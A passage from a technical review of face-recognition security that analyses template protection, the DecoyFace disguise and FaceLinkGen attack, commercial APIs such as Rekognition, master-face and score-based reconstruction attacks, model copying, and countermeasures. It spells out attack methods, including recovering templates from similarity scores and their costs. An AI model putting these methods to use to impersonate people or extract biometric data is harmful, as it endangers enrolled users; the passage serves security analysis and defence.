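3. The key service compares the two fingerprints and releases the key to the templates only if they match.
4. If an administrator changes the software to copy the templates, the fingerprint changes and the key service refuses.

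If a bank sets this up well, the live database may be even harder to reach than premise 2 assumes, because its administrators can run the system without being able to read the templates.

However, someone at the bank still has to approve new versions of the software, and that person could approve a malicious one. A bug in the approved software could also leak the templates, and the fingerprint would still match. And a bank that distrusts AWS has to rely on AWS's own Nitro cards, security chip and hypervisor.

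The shield does not stop an impostor at the login page, because the software inside still has to process every login attempt and will accept a good adversarial example just as it would on an ordinary machine.

### Disguising the face before upload

Another remedy is for the user's phone to alter the picture before sending it, so that the server can recognise the person without seeing the face. Researchers usually test such schemes against an "honest but curious" server, which runs the login correctly while a party with access to it tries to learn what it can from the data. In a hosted system, that party could be the bank, a host whose staff can read the server's memory, or an intruder who has taken over the server.

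Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyFace*, propose to mislead this party by giving it somebody else's face. Their system divides the recognition model between the phone and the server:

1. The phone runs the first layers of the model, which turn the picture into about 200,000 numbers.
2. It separates the information that is most useful for redrawing the picture from the rest.
3. It replaces the information useful for redrawing with data from a stranger's face, the decoy.
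4. It divides the rest into 16 groups, keeps three from the real user and fills the other 13 with data from other people's pictures.
5. The server removes the decoy and recognises the user from what remains.

Ren and colleagues trained two kinds of network to reconstruct the user's face from the data the phone sends. Both produced realistic faces, but these matched the real user only 2.93% and 0.74% of the time on the LFW dataset. Against MinusFace, an earlier scheme, the same attacks succeeded 83.61% and 38.28% of the time.

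The disguise did not greatly reduce accuracy. DecoyFace judged 99.77% of LFW pairs correctly. On IJB-C, a harder collection, it accepted 93.35% of genuine matches at the NIST limit of accepting one stranger in 10,000.

*FaceLinkGen* first appeared in February 2026, and its current version also tests DecoyFace. Its attack looks for the person's identity instead of trying to redraw the original picture. It starts with two identical copies of a public ArcFace model and many public photographs, each of which the attacker also puts through the disguise. One copy sees the original photograph and never changes. The other sees the disguised version and learns to produce the same embedding, by minimising

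loss = 1 − cosine(embedding from disguised version, embedding from original)

After training, the second copy can turn a new user's disguised data into an ordinary embedding. A public image generator, Arc2Face, then turns the embedding into a face.

The researchers trained the attack on photographs of 30,000 people and tested it on 2,000 others. They used the commercial services Face++ and Amazon to judge whether the resulting faces showed the right person:

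| Disguise | Redrawing the picture, judged by Face++ | *FaceLinkGen*, judged by Face++ | *FaceLinkGen*, judged by Amazon | *FaceLinkGen*, compared with another photograph by Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 99.8% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 78.4% |
| PartialFace | 100% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 89.0% |
| DecoyFace | 1.4% | 81.0% | 74.9% | 41.9% |

The decoy therefore works against an attacker who tries to reconstruct the picture, but usually fails against one who tries to identify the user. The server has to recognise the user from the data it receives, so that data must contain identifying information, which an attacker can train a second model to extract.

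The test in the last column most closely resembles an attack on another organisation. Faces generated from undisguised photographs passed it 92.6% of the time. MinusFace and PartialFace lowered that rate slightly, while DecoyFace more than halved it.

Like the randomised fuzzy extractor, MinusFace had looked strong because its tests were weak. Its designers had reported that it resisted redrawing attacks, but they had tested it against a poorly trained attacker. When the researchers trained the redrawing attack with the original MinusFace method, it never succeeded. Changing the network and the training procedure raised its success rate to 99.8%.

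The DecoyFace figures are less certain because its code is not public and the researchers had to rebuild it with a tool for reproducing scientific papers. Their version leaked the user's identity to the redrawing attack 2.61% of the time, close to the original's 2.93%, which suggests that the copy is reasonably faithful. On 200 computer-generated faces, *FaceLinkGen* succeeded less often against DecoyFace, 66.0% of the time according to Face++ and 41.5% according to Amazon's service. The researchers used the two services in place of human judges and did not try to log in anywhere, so the tests included no liveness check.

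A curious server may not need to generate a face to identify a user, because it could use the recovered embedding to search a collection of named photographs. *FaceLinkGen* measures this kind of linking for another type of disguise, which people apply to photographs before posting them online to stop face-search engines from indexing them. In a search of 107,676 pictures, with either the search picture or its match disguised, the attack ranked the right person first 48.4% to 89.6% of the time, depending on the disguise.

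Limiting how often the provider can run the disguise would offer only modest protection. Against MinusFace, the attack came close to its best result with photographs of about 2,000 people.

*FaceLinkGen* recommends adding a secret key that only the user holds, so that the provider cannot learn to undo the disguise by practising on other people's pictures. The user then has to keep the key, and someone who loses the phone that stores it may have to enrol again.

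The researchers' other suggestion is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare faces without decrypting them. They cite a 2020 system that takes 2.83 milliseconds per pair of faces. That is easily fast enough for a bank login, which needs one comparison. Searching a database of a million people one at a time would take

1,000,000 × 0.00283 seconds = 2,830 seconds

or about 47 minutes. More computers would shorten this, at a price. If the phone computes the embedding before encrypting it, the bank also has to put its recognition model on every customer's phone, where an attacker may be able to extract it.

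## Commercial recognition APIs

Premise 6 also covers API suppliers, and Wang and colleagues name Amazon Rekognition, AWS's recognition service, as an example. Unlike a cloud host, an API supplier always has the model, and it often runs the liveness check too.

### What the supplier keeps and returns

How much else the supplier holds depends on the service. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* and Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Face*, a page about the competing Azure Face service, describe quite different policies:

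| | Amazon Rekognition | Azure Face |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Kept for faces that the customer adds to a searchable collection | Kept for up to 24 hours after a one-off comparison, and until the customer deletes them for enrolled people |
| Images | AWS may keep them | Not kept after analysis |
| Answer to a request | A similarity score | A match decision or a list of candidates, sometimes with a confidence score |
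| Export of templates | Not possible, according to one customer | Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its transfer tool |
| Use of images for training | Yes, unless the customer opts out | No |
| Who may sign up | Anyone with an AWS account | Approved customers |

AWS gives conflicting accounts of whether Rekognition keeps the images customers submit. Its developer page *Understanding non-storage and storage API operations* says that it does not, but AWS's FAQs say that AWS may store the images and use them to improve its AI. AWS also offers to delete submitted images on request, which suggests that it keeps some. A bank should probably plan for its images being stored and used in this way.

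According to the Rekognition FAQs, only authorised AWS employees can access the content the service processes. This is a weaker promise than AWS makes for its rented Nitro machines, where it says staff have no technical means of access. Premise 6 is therefore much stronger for API suppliers than for cloud hosts. The supplier has the weights, some of its employees can access customers' content, and it has the templates if the customer stores them with it.

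The supplier probably also has "the token", or whatever secret protects the templates, because its service must be able to read them to compare faces. Microsoft lets customers manage their own encryption keys, but its service still has to use them. The supplier may not have the names, since a customer can file templates under reference numbers and keep the list of names itself.

### One supplier for many customers

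When a customer buys face recognition through a commercial API, its own staff and contractors can see the requests and responses but not the model's weights. An outsourced developer who falls out with the customer therefore cannot take a copy of the model.

In exchange, many customers depend on one company's security. Suppose that 1,000 organisations run their own databases, and each has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year. On average, ten of them leak. If they all move their templates to a supplier with a 0.1% chance of leaking everything, the average falls to

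1,000 × 0.001 = 1

but when a leak does happen, it exposes all 1,000 organisations at once. The numbers are invented, but the BioStar 2 exposure followed this pattern on a smaller scale. The customer also doesn't decide how many copies of its data exist. In a service description for British public bodies, AWS (2026) says that it replicates face collections automatically.

Because customers share the same model, a face that fools Rekognition at one company may also fool it at every other company that uses a similar threshold, and none of these companies can retrain the model.

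A company that changes supplier may be unable to take its stored face data with it. DF Studio, an image-management service that uses Rekognition, tells its customers that this data "cannot be downloaded, or transferred to another system". Microsoft decided to retire a tool that moved biometric data from one Azure Face subscription to another. These restrictions make theft harder, because a dishonest employee of the customer cannot download the templates. But they also give a company that may want to change supplier a reason to keep every enrolled photograph, which a thief can use against any model.

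### How the supplier's name gets out

Companies often have to tell people what happens to their face data. The sample notice AWS provides to its customers says only that the company "uses a service provider", while Microsoft's suggested wording names Microsoft. Amazon's *About Facial Data*, a notice for people whose identity Amazon checks, names Rekognition and Persona.

A company could withhold its supplier's name where the law allows, but people have good reasons to want to know who holds their biometric data. Withholding it might not help much, because suppliers publish customer lists as advertising.

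### Buying access to the target's model

An attacker who knows the supplier may be able to buy queries to the same model, though not to the target company's templates. Paik and Hwang tested how much this access helps an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's face and gets only five, ten or thirty login attempts, each answered with yes or no.

A "master face" attack looks for faces that match unusually many people. Earlier master faces did no better against modern models than ordinary photographs of strangers. But embeddings are spread unevenly, and a face whose embedding lies in a crowded region matches more people. An attacker with a map of the embeddings could choose the five, ten or thirty positions that cover the most people.

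Rekognition returns scores, not embeddings, but the scores are enough to draw the map. Someone who has only a table of distances between cities can draw all the cities in the right arrangement, though without knowing which way is north. Similarity scores between photographs fix the arrangement of their embeddings in the same way:

S = AᵀA = (RA)ᵀ(RA)

Here the columns of A are the unknown embeddings, S holds the cosines between them, and R is any rotation. The attacker can recover RA but not A, which is enough because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so crowded regions stay crowded. Rekognition's score is not a cosine, so Paik and Hwang first had to estimate the formula relating the score to the cosine. They then used a known reconstruction method to produce a face for each chosen position.

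Mapping photographs of 93,431 people cost about $100, at a tenth of a cent per request or stored picture. The attacker pays this once and can reuse the map against any number of victims.

Rekognition was the only commercial service in the study, alongside several public models, and the researchers did not attack any company's login. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000, the NIST limit, these are the percentages of people an attacker could impersonate:

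| Collection of faces | Attempts | Ordinary photographs | Master faces made on a public model | Master faces made with Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 5 | 0.049% | 0.039% | 0.143% |
| LFW | 10 | 0.098% | 0.091% | 0.199% |
| LFW | 30 | 0.294% | 0.468% | 0.817% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 5 | 0.055% | 0.189% | 0.158% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 10 | 0.111% | 0.265% | 0.328% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 30 | 0.332% | 0.568% | 1.039% |

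Buying access doubled or tripled the attacker's chances compared with using ordinary photographs, but a free public model did slightly better than bought access in one of the six cases. Paik and Hwang report results for the settings that worked best, which a real attacker might not find.

The attack is almost useless against one chosen victim, but it makes more sense for an attacker willing to break into any account. With ten attempts at each of 10,000 accounts, such an attacker could expect to enter 20 to 33 of them, instead of 10 or 11.

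Many customers probably use a stricter threshold than the one in the table, since AWS's default is 80 out of 100. Paik and Hwang found that a threshold of about 45 limited false matches to one in 10,000, and about 69 limited them to one in 100,000. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) also found very low scores for strangers, with 300 pairs of different people averaging 0.94 and none scoring above 10. At a threshold of 69, ten master faces matched only 0.05% to 0.06% of people, though this was three to four times the rate for ordinary photographs. The paper's largest improvement was 9.5 times, from 0.008% to 0.076%, against a public model.

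Small rates matter more in a system that searches everyone on file. Take a door that opens for any of 1,000 employees and accepts one stranger in 100,000. On LFW, each person had a 0.059% chance of matching at least one of ten master faces. If those chances are independent, the attacker gets in with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00059)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

With ten ordinary photographs, the rate per person was 0.014%, which gives a result of about 0.13. The attacker would still have to show the faces to a camera and pass any liveness check, which the study did not test.

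### What a similarity score gives away

Paik and Hwang's attacker sees scores only for their own pictures. Scores from comparing a picture with the victim's template reveal far more. In 2019, Tan and Zhou described a self-service machine at a Chinese border-control office that displayed the similarity score after each attempt. They asked five developers about this practice, and none thought the score was sensitive.

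Each distance is sensitive because it narrows down where the template can be. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, so it was a point on a map. If an attacker learns the point's distance from one known location, the point must lie on a circle around that location. A second distance, from another known location, gives a second circle, and the two circles meet in at most two places. A third distance usually shows which of them is right.

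The same reasoning works with 512 numbers. If x is the victim's template, and a and b are the embeddings of two pictures that the attacker submitted, then

|x − a|² = d₁² and |x − b|² = d₂²

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the squared x and leaves

2x · (b − a) = d₁² − d₂² + |b|² − |a|²

This is a linear equation in which only x is unknown. In general, 513 exact distances give 512 such equations, enough to calculate the whole template. A yes-or-no answer only shows whether x is within the threshold distance, and since nearly every stranger gets a no, the answer reveals very little.

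Tan and Zhou then turned recovered templates into faces. The recognition model accepted about 94% of these faces as the right person (Tan and Zhou give both 93.65% and 93.75%). To do the full calculation, the attacker must compute a and b, which requires the model or a service that returns embeddings.

### From 40,000 scores to 100

Newer attacks don't need embeddings from the target. The attack in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) starts from an average face, tries a random change in both directions, and moves towards the higher score. It repeats this about 20,000 times, which takes 40,000 queries per victim, more than any login would allow.

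*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only 100 scores. The attacker submits a fixed set of faces whose embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, so each score gives one coordinate of the victim's embedding. Because different recognition models arrange faces in similar ways, the attacker can rebuild the victim's position in their own model's embedding space and generate a face from it.

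A hundred coordinates out of 512 may seem too few. But even if the 100 directions were random, the cosine between the recovered embedding and the true one would be about

√(100/512) ≈ 0.44

That is already above the 0.41 that FaceNet required in Wang and colleagues' tests. Faces also vary more in some directions than in others, so well-chosen directions capture more. Under ideal conditions, Kim and colleagues reached an average cosine of 0.64, and over 97% of the recovered embeddings passed a threshold that accepts one stranger in a million.

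The full attack succeeded against Rekognition for 92.8% of LFW faces at a threshold of 99, which AWS recommends for police use. An earlier method with the same number of queries succeeded for 13.9% at a lower threshold of 90. On public models set to accept one stranger in a million, the new attack succeeded between 33% and 89% of the time, so a threshold of 99 may be less strict than it sounds.

Reconstruction attacks have improved quickly. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) enrolled 5,000 people in Rekognition and Azure and searched for them with faces reconstructed from embeddings. The best method found the right person less than 5% of the time. Newer tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 2022 result is now far too outdated for a supplier to rely on.

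Whether the new attack is realistic depends on who can see the scores. Rekognition sends them to its customer, such as a bank, not to the person logging in. An outsider gets them only if the bank passes them on, as the border machine did. Kim and colleagues call their scenario practical. But Paik and Hwang say that such attackers are often assumed to be insiders, such as developers who can query the system unnoticed, and that security standards often treat this kind of access as unrealistic.

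An outsider with a photograph of the victim can get useful scores by comparing other pictures with it from their own account. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) used one batch of 100 images to create faces that look unlike the victim, and Rekognition matched them to the victim over 93% of the time at its default threshold. Paik and Hwang class this as an attack in which the attacker chooses the enrolled picture, so the rate may be lower when a bank has enrolled a different one.

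### Inferring who trained the model

A model's answers can also reveal something about its training data. Katzav, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *AdversariaLeak*, tested whether an outsider could find out, for example, if a model had learned mostly from men. Their method has four steps:

1. Train one substitute model on men only and another on women only.
2. Alter pairs of photographs of the same person until a substitute model wrongly treats them as two people.
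3. Keep the pairs that fool only one of the two substitutes.
4. Send them to the target model and see which group fools it more often.

If the pairs made on the men-only model work better, the target was probably trained mostly on men too. The attacker needs only yes-or-no answers from the target. The researchers tested the method on gender, age and whether the men had stubble. When the training data was imbalanced, the method always identified the majority. It needed as few as 24 queries if the attacker knew the design of the model's final layers, and 60 if not. Two older methods made mistakes even with thousands of queries.

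The method infers which group is the majority in the training data, but not its percentage. In tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it usually favoured one group even when the training data were evenly balanced. Katzav and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained network inside their models, which had learned mainly from pictures of women. The attacker's models and the target seem to have shared that network in these tests, an advantage that a customer of a commercial API would not normally have. The main experiments did not include a commercial service.

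This information is of little use to an impostor. It does not show who is enrolled, though it might suggest which groups the model performs poorly on. The supplier has more to lose, since the composition of its training data may be a trade secret.

### Copying the model

A customer who records enough of an API's answers can train a second model to reproduce them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this idea to work from 2016 on simple models. A 2017 study extended it to image classifiers and used the copies to prepare adversarial examples. For preparing such examples against a supplier's face model, a good copy of that model would be a much better substitute than a public model.

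The evidence that attackers can copy face-recognition models is thin. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) reports copies that reached up to 95% of the original model's accuracy, even though the attacker saw only the original's final answers. But those models recognised emotions, a task with only a few possible answers. A model that tells people apart has to work on faces that neither it nor its copy has seen before.

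Price would probably not stop a determined attacker. *DivQAT* (2025) notes that some methods, which generate their own query images, need millions of queries, while a simpler one uses public pictures and needs fewer. At AWS's price, five million requests would cost

5,000,000 × $0.001 = $5,000

which is much less than the $50,000 to $200,000 a year that Face++ charged for an offline licence in 2020.

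Paik and Hwang's map could be a cheaper starting point for copying Rekognition. For about $100, they obtained approximate, rotated embeddings of more than 93,000 faces. A model trained to reproduce these embeddings should make decisions similar to Rekognition's, because rotation does not change the distances between them. Paik and Hwang mention copying as a possible use of their technique but did not try it. None of these works reports a successful copy of a commercial model that identifies people.

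### Answering less

A bank can prevent most score recovery by hiding the score from the person at the camera. Honest users lose almost nothing. One developer told Tan and Zhou that managers need the score on screen to adjust a machine to poor lighting. Managers could read it in a protected log instead. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* requires customers to set strong technical limits on inputs and outputs.

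If the supplier withheld scores from its customers, the cost would be higher. A bank and a photo library need different thresholds, and they use scores to choose them. The supplier could let each customer name a threshold and answer only yes or no, but an attacker could then ask about the same pair of pictures at different thresholds. Each answer halves the range of possible scores, so after seven requests the attacker knows the score to within

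100 / 2⁷ ≈ 0.8 points

The supplier would therefore have to offer only a few fixed thresholds. Even that would not stop *AdversariaLeak*, which works with yes-or-no answers.

Paik and Hwang suggest adding random noise to the scores, because their map is sensitive to small errors, but they did not test this. Noise would also affect genuine customers who score close to the threshold. If the threshold is 80 and the noise is uniformly random between −5 and +5, a customer whose true score is 82 would fail 30% of the time. An attacker could send each request 100 times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise to about a tenth but make the attack cost about 100 times as much. The supplier could prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same pair of pictures, but the attacker could get around that by altering the pictures slightly each time.

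### Limiting who asks, and how often

A cap on a customer's total requests is a poor defence. Paik and Hwang spent $100 on roughly 100,000 requests, and a bank with 200,000 face logins a day sends twice that many daily. A cap low enough to stop the attack would also block the supplier's largest customers. An attacker could also spread the requests over several accounts, a threat that *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes for AI services in general.

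A limit on attempts against each enrolled person works better, since few people need to log in hundreds of times a day. A limit of ten a day would stop an attack that takes 40,000 queries, but an attack that takes 100 would need only ten days. The limit also lets a stranger lock someone out by failing on purpose. It offers no protection when a customer supplies both pictures to be compared, because that request involves no enrolled person.

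Vetting makes it harder for an attacker to become a customer. Microsoft introduced it for face recognition in June 2022 and gave existing customers a year to apply. Microsoft also bars US police departments from using the service. Honest applicants have to explain how they plan to use the service and wait for a decision, which is probably harder for a small company or an independent researcher than for a bank. Vetting does not stop a dishonest employee of an approved customer or a thief with a leaked API key.

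Access rules also affect what the public knows about each service. The recent attacks on Rekognition were possible partly because anyone can buy access to it. The lack of similar results for Azure Face may mean only that fewer researchers can test it.

Finally, a supplier can watch for suspicious patterns of requests. A single request from someone copying a model looks harmless, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out for language models, but many requests together can reveal a pattern. Kim and colleagues note that attacks that adjust each picture according to the previous score produce a recognisable pattern. Their own attack avoids this by choosing all 100 pictures in advance. A supplier could look for repeated use of the same 100 faces, but an attacker could switch to a different set.

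Monitoring reduces honest users' privacy somewhat, because the supplier has to store information about what they sent. In recent versions of its liveness service, Microsoft creates a face template and stores it for up to 48 hours unless the customer turns abuse monitoring off. Customers can also give each device an identifier that links its sessions over the same 48 hours. An attacker could avoid both measures by waiting three days between attempts.
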